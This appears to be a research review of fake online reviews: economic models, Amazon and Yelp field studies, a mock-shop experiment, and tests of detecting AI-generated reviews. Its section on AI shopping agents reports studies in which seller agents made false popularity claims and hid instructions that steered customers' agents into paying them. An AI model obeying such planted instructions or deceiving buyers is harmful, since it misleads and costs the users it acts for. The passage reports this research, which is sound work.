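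If all honest reviewers held back in this way, rave reviews would disappear and naive buyers would choose as well as aware ones. This works only if naive buyers and fake reviews are uncommon enough. If half of reviews were fake, fewer than about 17% of buyers could be naive. It is also a lot to expect of people reviewing everyday products.

### Paying for reports that agree

A platform could also pay people to be honest, but it doesn't know the truth and can only compare reports with each other. *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments* (Jurca and Faltings, 2007) uses the example of a plumber to explain how such payments can still work.

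Customers think there is an 80% chance that the plumber is good. A good plumber satisfies 90% of customers and a bad one 15%, so a new customer expects a 75% chance of a good job. After a good job, that customer puts the next customer's chance of a good job at 87%. After a bad job, the estimate is only 39%. The platform pays a customer whose report matches another customer's, with $1.54 for two positive reports and $2.62 for two negative ones. The negative match pays more because it is less likely.

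If the other customer reports honestly, a customer earns $1 more on average by reporting honestly too. After a good job, a positive report earns an average of $1.34 (87% of $1.54) and a negative one earns 34 cents. After a bad job, a negative report earns $1.60 and a positive one earns 60 cents.

But customers who agree to report "negative" every time always match and collect $2.62 each, compared with an average of about $1.40 for honest reporting. Jurca and Faltings had already shown that every scheme of this type has the same flaw when reports are either positive or negative and the platform compares each report with only one other.

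Their solution is to compare each report with several others and pay nothing if all the reports agree. With four customers, a positive report earns $6.29 if exactly two of the other three are positive, and a negative report earns $12.37 if exactly one of the other three is positive.

This prevents collusion by customers who can agree only on a single answer for everyone, but not by someone who controls all four accounts. That person can file one positive and three negative reports without hiring the plumber. Each negative report has exactly one positive among the other three, so the accounts collect $37.11 in total, while four honest customers would expect about $7.29. In their longer paper, *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, Jurca and Faltings say that resistance is "clearly impossible" when one person controls every identity.

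The prospects are better if some reports come from honest strangers, because a platform can then set payments so that the owner of several accounts earns most by reporting what those accounts experienced overall. In 5,000 randomly generated cases, a single honest report was usually enough. The payments grew exponentially once the scheme had to withstand fakes making up more than half of the accounts.

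The payments also have to outweigh what a reviewer can earn from others by lying. In the plumber example, an honest report earns only $1 more than a false one. If the plumber offers $50 for a positive review, the platform has to multiply its payments by 50, to about $70 per honest report, which is more than most review sites could afford.

People also may not respond to these incentives as the theory predicts. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) reports an experiment in which paid online workers told the truth more often for a fixed fee than when their pay depended on agreement. Paid raters can also agree without conspiring. If they all ask the same chatbot, their answers may match whether or not they are right.

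### What market data can test

Dellarocas's condition is hard to measure directly, but it is easier to check whether sellers of better or worse products buy more fakes. In *Fraud detection in online consumer reviews*, Hu, Liu and Sambamurthy (2010) reported that manipulation on Amazon and Barnes & Noble seemed to fall as quality rose, which is the case in which fakes make ratings less informative. They had to infer the manipulation from the reviews, so records of sellers soliciting fakes are better evidence.

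A second test is what happens after a seller stops buying fake reviews. Later customers should be satisfied if sellers use fakes to get good products noticed, and feel cheated if the products are poor. On Amazon, He and colleagues found that ratings fell and one-star reviews became more common, which suggests that the products were poor. The increase in one-star reviews is stronger evidence than the fall in the average rating, which is weak on its own because any inflated rating should drift down once the fakes stop.

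The prediction that buyers discount ratings is the hardest to test, because a researcher has to show people the same ratings and vary how much those people trust them. *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) reports an online experiment in which fake reviews had less effect on people who distrusted reviews, and an educational warning reduced the harm by 44%.

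Buyers who know how much faking there is can still misjudge firms if they don't know which ones are doing it. Suppose the poor firm fakes a full star and the good firm fakes nothing, so both display 4.0. A buyer who knows that the average inflation is half a star marks each down to 3.5, which is half a star too high for the poor firm and half a star too low for the good one. Gandhi and colleagues found that Amazon shoppers had a reasonable idea of how common fake reviews were but were poor at spotting which products used them.

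## Market data and experiments on what fake reviews do to buyers and sellers

We need data, not just economic models, to find out how much a seller gains from a better rating and whether the sellers who fake one have good products or bad ones. Results from field experiments, sales records and mock shops are fairly consistent on both questions, but they vary more on how much buyers lose.

### What a good rating is worth

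*The Value of Reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment in which an established dealer in vintage postcards sold matched lots under the usual name and under new names with no history. Buyers paid about 8% more for lots sold under the established name. This gap is an example of the dues that newcomers pay.

Michael Luca's *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* used the way Yelp rounded ratings to estimate their effect on restaurants' revenue. Yelp rounded averages to the nearest half star, so a restaurant averaging 3.74 showed 3.5 stars and one averaging 3.76 showed 4. Two such restaurants are about equally good, so any jump in revenue between them is probably due to the displayed rating. Luca estimated that an extra star raised revenue by 5% to 9%. Independent restaurants accounted for the effect, presumably because diners already know what to expect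 from a chain.

Luca also found that diners responded more strongly to a rating when it was based on many reviews, or on reviews by people with Yelp's "Elite" badge. A reviewer's number of Yelp friends made no difference, so someone who wants to influence diners has a reason to earn the badge but not to collect friends.

### Signs of faking in hotel and restaurant reviews

Early researchers could rarely tell which reviews were fake, so they looked for patterns that only faking would explain. In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) compared reviews of the same hotels on two sites. Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked through it, while TripAdvisor accepted them from anyone, which made faking much cheaper there. Independent hotels with small owners had relatively more five-star reviews on TripAdvisor than on Expedia, and hotels next door to them had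 relatively more bad ones. Differences between the sites' travellers would not easily explain the bad reviews of neighbouring hotels, because there is no obvious reason for travellers' opinions of a hotel to depend on who owns the one next door.

Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, studied the roughly 16% of restaurant reviews that Yelp's software had filtered out as suspicious. Restaurants with few reviews or recent bad ones were more likely to have suspicious praise, and chains were less likely to have it. Suspicious criticism was more common for restaurants that faced more competition.

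Yelp's filter makes mistakes, however. If it is more likely to flag genuine reviews of little-known restaurants, some of the apparent cheating by restaurants with few reviews may not be real. Luca and Zervas therefore also looked at businesses that Yelp had caught soliciting fake reviews in a sting, and found a similar pattern.

### Watching sellers buy reviews

*Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, summarises a study that directly observed the buying of fake reviews. Research assistants joined private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers look for reviewers. Over nine months they recorded about 1,500 products whose sellers were soliciting reviews, and the researchers then tracked those products on Amazon.

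*The Welfare Consequences of Fake Reviews*, a presentation to the FTC by Gandhi and Hollenbeck (2023), describes how refund schemes work in these groups. A seller or broker posts a picture and a short description of the product, and a reviewer replies privately with proof of an Amazon account. The seller insists on five stars. The refund covers the price, tax and payment fee, and occasionally comes with a commission of $5 to $10. Many reviewers never test the product or even open the box.

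Gandhi and Hollenbeck followed about 23 of the most active groups each week. These groups averaged 16,000 members and 568 seller posts a day each, or about 13,000 posts a day in total, though many of the posts must have advertised the same products.

In the weeks after sellers began recruiting fake reviewers, the average rating of their products' new reviews rose from about 4.3 to 4.5 stars, and the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled. The rise in ratings began to fade after two weeks. Average sales rose from around 16 units a week to roughly 20, and the products moved up Amazon's search results and kept their higher positions for several weeks.

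These figures don't show that the reviews caused the extra sales. Many sellers cut their prices and bought more advertising at the same time. The reviewers' own purchases also count as sales, which would raise the numbers even if no other customer saw the reviews.

In mid-March 2020, Amazon deleted reviews at a much higher rate than usual, which created a natural experiment. Sellers who recruited reviewers during the purge or just before it ran the same kind of campaign as other sellers but kept few of the reviews. He and colleagues used them as a comparison group and measured how much more sales improved for sellers who recruited at other times. This "difference in differences" removes the effect of anything both groups did, including discounts, advertising and, at least roughly, the reviewers' own purchases.

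The fake reviews improved a product's sales rank by an estimated 16%. Amazon's best-selling product has rank 1, so a 16% improvement would move a product from 10,000th place to about 8,400th. Sales didn't necessarily rise by 16%, because rank and sales don't move in proportion.

The estimate is reliable only if the purge worked and the two groups are alike, with similar marketing and sales that moved in parallel before the purge. He and colleagues checked these conditions and concluded that they held. However, the purge coincided with the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. The calculation allows for shocks that affect all products in the same week, but a surge in demand for only some kinds of product would be harder to correct for.

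### Good products or bad ones

In Dellarocas's model, sellers can use fake reviews like advertising, to get good products noticed. If Amazon sellers mainly did this, their sales and ratings should stay high after they stop buying fake reviews.

Within eight weeks of the last recruiting post, the average rating of new reviews fell from 4.4 to 4.1 stars. Sales also dropped, and He and colleagues report that the share of one-star reviews rose substantially, particularly for young products. The advertising explanation should work best for young products, since they have had the least time to earn a reputation.

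Part of this change would happen even if customers were just as satisfied as before, because fake reviews no longer dilute the honest ones. Suppose ten reviews arrive in a week, including five fake positive reviews and one honest one-star review. Without the fakes, the one-star share doubles from 10% to 20%. But this effect can't explain why ratings ended up at 4.1, below the 4.3 they averaged before recruiting began, unless sellers had already been buying reviews that the researchers missed. The assistants searched for earlier posts by the same sellers, which makes missed purchases less likely.

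An average rating of 4.1 does not suggest that every product was junk, and sellers also bought fake reviews for products with many reviews and high ratings. Still, the results don't fit well with the idea that fake reviews mainly help good products get started.

Gandhi and Hollenbeck offer a simple reason why worse products might benefit more. Suppose two products both sell for $25, but one costs less to make because it is worse. The table shows the payments involved in one refunded review, assuming an 8% Amazon commission and no extra payment to the reviewer.

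| | Worse product | Better product |
|---|---|---|
| Seller repays the reviewer, with tax and fee | $27.37 | $27.37 |
| Seller receives from Amazon | $23.00 | $23.00 |
| Cost of making the product | $15.00 | $20.00 |
| Net cost of the review | $19.37 | $24.37 |
| Profit on each ordinary sale | $8.00 | $3.00 |
| Extra sales needed to break even | 2.4 | 8.1 |

The worse product needs less than a third as many extra sales. Some categories carry a 15% commission, which raises the numbers to 3.4 for the worse product and 20.9 for the better one. The comparison assumes that both products can charge the same price and that buyers don't return the bad one, so it explains sellers' incentives better than it predicts their behaviour.

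Openly paying for reviews can attract good sellers. Gandhi and colleagues report that earlier research on the Chinese marketplace Taobao found that high-quality sellers were the ones who chose to use openly incentivised reviews. Reviewers in such schemes typically get the same reward whether they praise or criticise the product, so a seller with a bad product would be paying for negative reviews.

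The main Amazon data come from around 2020, before language models were capable and widely available. They measure what a fake review was worth to a seller, but not how many fakes there are now. Making text easier to produce would not reduce the $19.37 in the table, because the refunded customer writes the review as part of the deal.

### Attacks on competitors

The same calculation suggests that fake criticism should be rare on Amazon. Anyone posting a one-star review from a verified purchase has to buy the competitor's product and gets none of the money back from Amazon. For a $25 product, that costs more than $26 with tax, and it gives the competitor a sale. The benefit is also smaller, because customers who are put off may buy from any of the other sellers.

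On sites that don't require a purchase, an attacker needs little more than an account and some text. This may be why the hotel and restaurant studies found signs of attacks, and why Lerman and colleagues saw a shift towards negative reviews among the unverified ones on Trustpilot.

Gu, Cao and Fang (2026), in *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms*, found that negative fake reviews in Apple's App Store pushed the targeted apps higher up the charts. Bad reviews may therefore hurt a product less where attention helps it, but this result comes from one store and may not apply to stores that rank products by star rating.

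### A mock shop with one bad product

Akesson and colleagues wanted to measure how much buyers lose because of fake reviews. This is difficult to do from sales records because nobody knows what customers would have bought without the fake reviews. They built a mock Amazon-style shop and recruited 10,000 people in Britain to use it. Each participant chose from five identically priced products in one category: dash-cams, headphones or cordless vacuum cleaners. The consumer group Which? had tested the products and classed one in each category as a "Best Buy" and another as a "Don't Buy". Participants didn't see these verdicts, but they had a chance of receiving the product they picked, which gave them a reason to choose carefully.

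The researchers randomly assigned participants to six groups:

- The control group saw accurate star ratings and informative reviews.
- A second group saw inflated stars on the Don't Buy product.
- A third saw the inflated stars and glowing fake text.
- A fourth saw the inflated stars and sloppy fake text, in which a reviewer might admit to being paid or review the wrong product.
- A fifth saw the same as the third, plus a platform endorsement of the bad product.
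- The last group saw everything the fifth did, plus a warning about fake reviews.

Inflated stars alone made participants 5.8 percentage points more likely to pick the Don't Buy product, a 55% increase over the control group. Adding glowing text raised the figure by about another 6 points. The sloppy text had similar effects, even though some of it had clear signs of being fake. People in that group were slightly less likely than the control group to say they had read the reviews, which may partly explain the result.

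If clumsy praise works about as well as convincing praise, a seller gains little with shoppers by using a language model to write better prose. Better prose might still help a review get past a platform's filters, but the experiment did not test this.

To measure how much the bad choices cost, Akesson and colleagues gave another 1,000 people full information about the products and asked what they would pay for each, using a method that rewarded honest answers. If these informed people valued the best headphones at $30 and the worst at $10, a participant who chose the worst instead of the best because of fake reviews lost $20. On average, inflated star ratings and glowing review text together cost participants about 12 cents per dollar spent.

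Participants who distrusted reviews lost 8 cents per dollar, while those who trusted them lost 13 cents. Fake reviews had larger effects on people who shopped online more often, who also spent less time on the task. Losses were slightly larger for vacuum cleaners, the most expensive of the three products, so higher stakes did not make people noticeably better at spotting fakes.

The warning cut the share of people choosing the Don't Buy product by 23%. But people mostly switched to mediocre products, and the share choosing the Best Buy did not change.

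The 12-cent figure applies to a shop where one product in five is bad, that product always has fake reviews, and everyone has to buy something. Real shoppers can leave without buying, and many look at products with no fake reviews. The experiment also kept prices fixed, while real sellers change theirs.

### Misinformation and mistrust

Gandhi and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how fake reviews affect a whole market, including prices. They separate misinformation, the direct effect of fake reviews persuading people to buy worse products, from mistrust, in which people doubt even honest good ratings because they know fakes exist.

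Gandhi and Hollenbeck needed a survey to measure mistrust. In the version they describe, which had 401 usable responses, online participants looked at ten product pages from categories they shopped in and estimated the chance that each seller had bought fake reviews. Participants earned more for accurate answers. The researchers randomly varied the rating and the number of reviews on each page to see how participants used them.

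This survey found that shoppers judge the overall amount of cheating well but individual products badly. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, a summary of the 2025 version, reports that participants were especially suspicious of five-star averages, which are a poor sign of cheating. They paid little attention to the number of reviews, although a large number is one of the best signs that a rating is credible. Participants thought they could spot fakes by their wording, but reading the reviews did not make them more accurate.

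They also underestimated the share of fake reviews on cheating products. Gandhi and Hollenbeck used the connections between reviewers and products to estimate that this share averaged 54%. In their model, a product's quality *q* is the chance that an honest customer leaves a positive review. If a share θ of its reviews are fake, the share of positive reviews rises to θ + (1 − θ)*q*.

If 54% of reviews are fake (θ = 54%), a product that satisfies 60% of its customers shows about 82% positive reviews. A shopper who knows that the seller cheats, but thinks that only 30% of the reviews are fake, would correct for the fakes and estimate that the product satisfies about 74% of its customers, which is still too high.

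The researchers combined these beliefs with weekly data on prices, ratings and sales for products whose sellers bought fake reviews and for their close competitors. In their demand model, a shopper weighs a product's price against its expected quality, which depends on the reviews and how much the shopper trusts them. With this model, they could simulate a market where the fake reviews were gone but shoppers remained mistrustful, or one where the fake reviews remained but every shopper trusted reviews, and then let sellers adjust their prices.

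Fake reviews raised unit sales by an average of 27.2% for the sellers who bought them and lowered honest sellers' sales by 4.4%, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Gandhi and colleagues estimated in their December 2024 draft that fake reviews led the typical seller who bought them to charge $0.23 more and the typical honest seller to charge $0.06 less.

In the draft, the estimated net loss to consumers was about $0.24 per purchase, or 1% of the median price. Nearly all of the harm came from misinformation. Mistrust also leads to mistakes, but according to the 2025 version, lower prices largely offset the resulting harm.

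A loss of 1% is far below the 12 cents per dollar in the mock shop, but Gandhi and colleagues averaged over a market in which many purchases are unaffected and some buyers get a discount. Akesson and colleagues measured losses among people choosing from a page where a bad product had heavily faked reviews. The smaller figure is better for estimating the total cost of fake reviews, and the larger one for estimating a shopper's risk when such a product is on the page.

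### Why a platform might not remove fakes quietly

Amazon earns a commission on each sale by an outside seller, even if the buyer later regrets it. If it deletes fake reviews without telling anyone, dishonest sellers sell less, but shoppers stay as suspicious as before and don't buy more from honest sellers. In the model, this policy reduces Amazon's revenue more in the short run than any other enforcement policy. The most lucrative policy would be to convince the public that enforcement is strict and remove only enough fakes to make that believable.

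It is less clear whether Amazon would gain from removing both the fake reviews and the mistrust. In the 2024 draft, it would lose slightly, but in the 2025 version Gandhi and colleagues conclude that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform. Because the sign changed between versions, the result probably depends on details of the model, and I would not put much weight on either sign. The finding about quiet removal is more reliable because it appears in both versions.

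The model also covers only the short run, so it leaves out shoppers who give up on a platform after too many disappointments. Losing those shoppers would give Amazon a stronger reason to act.

### When a business gets caught

The gains in the Amazon data went to sellers whose customers mostly didn't know about the fakes. But George Mason University (2026) reports that Yi Cao, an accounting professor there, concluded that getting caught manipulating its reputation on a platform like Yelp seriously damages a business. Scripps News' *Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (2026) describes the harm as a damaged reputation and a loss of consumer trust.

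This is compatible with the finding that fake reviews raise sales. If a campaign earns a business $1,000 and exposure would cost it $20,000, the campaign is profitable on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 5%. Cao's work concerns the size of the penalty and the Amazon studies concern the size of the gain, but neither shows how often cheats get caught.

Some platforms, including Yelp and TripAdvisor, publish alerts that name businesses caught using fake reviews. Watson, Matherly and Kirmani, in *How Fake Review Alerts Help the Platform*, found that consumers penalise these businesses and think better of the platform. Public alerts may therefore benefit platforms more than quiet removal does, because shoppers can see the enforcement.

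### When software does the shopping

People have begun to let AI agents compare and buy products. An agent could be harder to fool than a person because it can easily read hundreds of reviews. But it could also take star ratings at face value, like the naive buyers in the economic models.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), researchers put agents in a mock shop and randomly varied each product's price, rating, number of reviews, position on the page and promotional labels. This randomisation separated the effects of those features from the effects of the products themselves. Agents favoured better ratings and larger numbers of reviews, as people do, but the strength of the effect varied sharply between models. Models also chose very different products from the same selection.

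*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI agents had to visit every open product page, take notes and add the best product to the cart. Changes to ratings, prices and persuasive messages shifted their choices substantially, even though they had been told to collect all the information first.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) used AI agents to represent businesses as well as customers. Some business agents made false claims of popularity or expert approval, and others hid instructions to the customer's agent in their messages. Some models resisted all these tactics. Weaker models sent more money to businesses that merely claimed to be popular, and several models sent all their payments to businesses that hid instructions.

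Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, so the comparisons between models are out of date. The experiments also measured how agents respond to ratings and claims, not whether they can tell an honest review from a fake one. An agent influenced by ratings gives sellers the same reason to fake them as a human shopper does. If millions of people use the same model, a trick that fools it could affect all of them, whereas human shoppers make different mistakes.

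## Tests of whether generated reviews can be told from real ones

If a platform could tell from a review's wording that it was fake, it could discount the review no matter how many accounts the seller controlled. Researchers have tested how well people, general-purpose language models such as ChatGPT, and text detectors can do this. Text detectors are programs that judge from the words alone whether a text is fake or machine-written. Accuracy ranges from no better than chance to nearly perfect, depending on the judge and the source of the fakes.

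### Fakes written to order

To test a detector, researchers need reviews they know are fake. For *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) paid 400 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, $1 each to write one. The workers had to imagine that they worked in a hotel's marketing department and write a positive review as if they were a guest. The fakes covered 20 popular Chicago hotels. For comparison, the researchers took 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels with a similar spread of lengths. They left out reviews by first-time reviewers, which were more likely to be fake.

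Three student volunteers judged 160 of the reviews, half of them fake. They got 62%, 57% and 53% right, and only the best did clearly better than guessing. All three tended to believe the reviews were real, and one called fewer than 12% of them fake.

A simple program did much better, correctly classifying 89.8% of reviews of hotels it had not seen in training. It counted the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each review, along with broader categories such as emotional language, and learned which were more common in fakes. The fakes more often used "I" and "my" and mentioned husbands and vacations, while the real reviews more often mentioned bathrooms, floors and location. Ott and colleagues suggest that liars find it hard to invent spatial details.

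Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013), in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, tried the same method on commercial reviews. Yelp's software filters out suspicious reviews but leaves them publicly visible, so the researchers could compare filtered and unfiltered reviews of Chicago hotels and restaurants. They first repeated the earlier test on the commissioned fakes and classified 88.8% of the reviews correctly. On Yelp hotel reviews chosen to match that test as closely as possible, accuracy was at most 67.6%. When they trained the program on the commissioned fakes and tested it on Yelp's, accuracy fell to 52–55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

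The difference comes largely from how reviews in each dataset were labeled as fake. Commissioned reviews are certain to be fake, but their writers are unusual because they were paid a dollar and gained nothing more if a reader believed them. All the fakes also came from Mechanical Turk workers and all the real reviews from TripAdvisor users, so the program may have scored well partly by telling the two groups of writers apart. Mukherjee and colleagues measured the difference in vocabulary between fake and real reviews on a scale from 0 to 1, and found 0.27 for the commissioned set and 0.12 for Yelp hotels. They concluded that commercial fakers try to sound like other customers and give themselves away only by overusing a few words, such as "us", "price" and "feel". *Data Augmentation for Fake Reviews Detection in Multiple Languages and Multiple Domains* (2025) still describes crowdsourced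 fakes as very different from real ones.

The Yelp reviews have more realistic writers, but their labels come from Yelp's software, which can be wrong. If 15% of the labels were wrong, even a perfect detector would score only 85% against them. The 67.6% score may understate how much the wording reveals.

The uncertain labels also make the study's best-known result harder to interpret. Mukherjee and colleagues reached 86% accuracy by using reviewers' behaviour, such as how many reviews they posted in a day and how far their ratings differed from everyone else's. But the researchers suspected that Yelp's filter uses behaviour too. If it does, the 86% partly measures how well they reconstructed the filter, and we can't tell how much of it reflects success at finding fakes.

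### When a language model writes the reviews

Researchers can also get reliably labeled examples by generating reviews with a language model, because they know the model wrote them. In *Creating and detecting fake reviews of online products* (2022), Salminen, Kandpal and colleagues used GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to write reviews in the style of Amazon customers. They trained a detector by adapting RoBERTa, a small language model that researchers often use to classify text. According to *Mitigating Human and Computer Opinion Fraud via Contrastive Learning* (2023), the detector was right 96% of the time, while people did barely better than chance.

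Salminen and colleagues concluded that "machines can fight machines". Their generated reviews came from GPT-2, which produces poor text by today's standards, but researchers still use those reviews to test detectors. *An Optimized Machine Learning Classifier for Detecting Fake Reviews Using Extracted Features* (2025) reports accuracy above 95% on the same collection, which contains 20,216 reviews by GPT-2 and the same number by people. This result is weak evidence of how well detectors would work on reviews written by current models.

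Kovács (2024), in *The Turing test of online reviews*, repeated the human test with GPT-4. He took Yelp restaurant reviews from 2019, before capable chatbots existed, and had GPT-4 write similar ones in the same informal style. Participants earned a bonus if they classified at least 16 of 20 reviews correctly, according to AAU's *AI Can Write a More Believable Restaurant Review Than a Human Can*, an article from Yale. Only 6 of 151 people did. About one would have earned the bonus by guessing, so a few participants may have had some skill, but the group as a whole was right only about half the time.

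In a second experiment, participants rated each review on a five-point scale from "most likely human" to "most likely AI". They judged GPT-4's reviews to be human more often than human-written ones (64% of the time versus 53%), according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *AI gives itself five stars*.

Kovács found that AI detectors also failed to recognise the generated reviews. Tech Newsday's *Tests unable to distinguish AI from human reviews* (2024) reports that one of them, Copyleaks, labelled every generated review as human. Copyleaks is a general-purpose detector, though, and one trained on restaurant reviews might have done better.

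### People and seven language models on the same reviews

Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, tested whether people and language models could tell real product reviews from generated ones. They recruited 300 UK adults, chosen to reflect the national mix of age, sex and ethnicity, and analysed the 288 with complete answers. Each participant saw 50 reviews of home and kitchen products in random order. Half were real Amazon reviews, and OpenAI's o1 model had written the other half, with instructions to imitate the length, tone and imperfections of real ones. Participants marked each review "real" or "fake" and rated their confidence, without being told whether they were right.

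The researchers then showed the reviews to seven leading language models, including o1 itself. They asked each model about each review three times, in separate sessions where possible.

| Judge | Real reviews judged real | Generated reviews judged fake |
|---|---|---|
| People | 65.8% | 35.8% |
| ChatGPT-o1 | 100% | 1.3% |
| Grok-3 | 100% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 89.3% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 86.7% | 8.0% |
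| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 84.0% | 9.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80.0% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7% | 30.7% |

Participants correctly judged whether a review was real or generated 50.8% of the time. Their average confidence was 67 out of 100, but more confident participants were no more accurate. Familiarity with language models didn't improve accuracy, though younger participants did slightly better.

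The more stars a review had, the more likely people were to call it fake. This helped them catch glowing generated reviews but made them reject glowing real ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. It also made negative generated reviews harder to catch, which helps anyone using them to attack a competitor.

The language models had the opposite problem, which Meng and colleagues call a "veracity bias". Six of the seven labelled nearly every review real, and on average the models caught only 9% of the generated ones. o1 labelled its own reviews as generated in only one of 75 judgements. The models also tended to label longer reviews as real, so they did better on long real reviews and worse on long generated ones.

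If a tenth of a site's reviews were generated, a filter that labelled every review real would be right 90% of the time, but it would be useless because it would catch none of the generated ones.

The 288 participants made 14,400 judgements, which is plenty to measure how people respond to these 50 reviews, but how they would respond to other reviews is much less clear. One unusually obvious or convincing review can move its group's detection rate by up to four percentage points. All the reviews came from one product category, and one model wrote all the generated ones from the same set of instructions.

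The mix of star ratings probably mattered too. The real reviews averaged 4.4 stars and the generated ones 3.9. Participants distrusted praise, so this difference worked against them, and they might have scored somewhat better if the generated reviews had been as positive as the real ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 25 reviews in each group, even a sizeable difference could easily fail to reach significance.

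The language models had no training for the task and worked from one standard prompt with no labelled examples. Newer models have since replaced them. The results show that asking a leading chatbot in early 2025 whether a review was fake was a poor way to filter reviews, but they don't rule out better methods.

### Detectors trained for the job

For *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026) built a much larger collection of 78,724 generated reviews of businesses and services. Six language models wrote them, using 50 prompts and 117 tones. Each generated review started from a short summary of a real Google review posted before 2018, so it is very unlikely that AI wrote any of the originals.

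About a third of the generated reviews were left unedited. For another third, the model revised its own text twice to make it sound more human. The rest went through the kind of automatic rewriting people use to evade detectors.

The researchers trained RoBERTa on 70% of the collection and tested it on reviews they had set aside. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of a detector's flags that are correct with the share of target texts it finds, up to a maximum of 100%. They also tested the detector on reviews by three models absent from its training data, and on RAID, a public collection of human and generated texts made by other researchers.

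| What the detector was tested on | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Reviews set aside from the same collection | 99.98% |
| Google reviews of 100–300 words, new models | 99.94% |
| Google reviews of 20–100 words, new models | 99.37% |
| Health-app reviews of 100–300 words, new models | 100% |
| Health-app reviews of 20–100 words, new models | 99.59% |
| RAID film reviews | 40.58% |
| RAID news articles | 35.55% |
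| RAID Reddit posts | 30.39% |

New models barely affected the detector's performance. Shorter reviews were harder to classify, and the score on Google reviews was about ten times as far from perfect, but still very high. The detector also had little trouble with the rewritten reviews. They made up about a third of the generated reviews, so missing many of them would have made the first score much lower. However, the detector's training data included reviews rewritten with the same methods.

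The detector failed on the RAID collection, even on film reviews, though it caught every film review there by ChatGPT and GPT-4. Some of the drop therefore came from other models in the collection, which include GPT-2. The tests it passed were more like the training data than the table suggests, because Schäfer and colleagues used the same prompt templates for the new models as for the old ones. They acknowledge that the detector may have learned traces of those prompts.

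A detector trained on the Google reviews and all three kinds of RAID text scored above 95% on each. A platform could therefore fix many of these failures by adding the right training examples, but it has to know which ones to add. It can generate its own, but it can't be sure that sellers use similar prompts.

Hand-labelling reviews from real sites is not a reliable alternative. Schäfer and colleagues describe a 2025 dataset whose author collected Amazon reviews and judged which ones AI had written. If people can't tell AI reviews from human ones, a detector trained on such labels may learn to reproduce the labeller's guesses.

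Tests on other kinds of text show a similar pattern. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) describes detectors trained on ChatGPT's answers to questions and tested on answers by five other models. It reports AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random generated text higher than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. A RoBERTa detector scored between 0.976 and 0.993 on the other models' answers when the type of question stayed the same. On a different set of questions, a detector built on a related model, DeBERTa, scored between 0.499 and 0.607.

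*A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) points out that new language models appear too often for anyone to collect training samples from all of them. The other tests suggest that this may be a smaller problem for detectors than a change in subject or in how people prompt the models.

### How "indistinguishable" and "over 99%" can both be true

The subtitle of Meng and colleagues' paper calls generated reviews "Indistinguishable to Humans and Machines", yet Schäfer and colleagues' detector was almost perfect. One reason for the difference is that the detector was trained on about 55,000 labelled generated reviews, while Meng and colleagues' participants had no labelled examples and no feedback.

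A detector can also use differences that readers are unlikely to notice. In the Google collection, generated reviews averaged about eight more distinct adjectives than human ones, though differences in length may explain some of that gap.

Longer reviews also give a detector more evidence. Meng and colleagues found that Amazon's home and kitchen reviews averaged 30 words. The basic generated reviews in the Google collection averaged 194. If each word multiplied the odds in favour of the true author by 1.02 on average, a detector starting from even odds would reach 1.8 to 1 (64% confidence) after 30 words and about 47 to 1 (98%) after 194. This exaggerates the gain, because real words are not independent pieces of evidence, but it shows how a faint pattern can become clear in a longer text.

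An AI company can also watermark its model's text by building a hidden statistical pattern into the choice of words. Meng and colleagues note that current watermarks don't work on very short texts such as reviews.

Finally, nobody in these tests was trying to beat the specific detector being tested. A seller can see which reviews survive on a site and change approach, so a detector has to work against new methods. Schäfer and colleagues cite research showing that rewriting text by hand evades detectors better than automatic rewriting but is harder to do. A detector that forces sellers to rewrite by hand brings back some of the labour cost that language models removed, even if it doesn't stop every fake.

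### How many of a detector's flags are right

Most of these tests use roughly equal numbers of real and generated reviews. If the same detector is used on a site where generated reviews are less common, a larger share of the reviews it flags will be real.

Suppose a site receives 10,000 reviews, of which 1,000 are generated. A detector that catches 95% of the generated reviews flags 950 of them. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also wrongly flags 90 of the 9,000 human-written reviews, so about 91% of its flags are correct (950 of 1,040). At a 5% false positive rate, it wrongly flags 450, and only about 68% of its flags are correct (950 of 1,400).

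| Share of reviews that are generated | Correct flags at a 1% false positive rate | Correct flags at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 95% |
| 10% | 91% | 68% |
| 3% | 75% | 37% |
| 1% | 49% | 16% |

The 3% row is close to The Transparency Company's estimate of how common AI-generated text was in reviews of home, legal and medical services. At that level, a detector with a 5% false positive rate would be wrong about most of the reviews it flagged.

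Mukherjee and colleagues tested a detector that used only the words in hotel reviews. Its F1 score for finding filtered reviews was about 69% when half the reviews were filtered, but 32% at the natural proportion of 14%. The change in proportion accounts for nearly all of the drop, because it would lower the score to about 33% even if the detector's error rates stayed the same.

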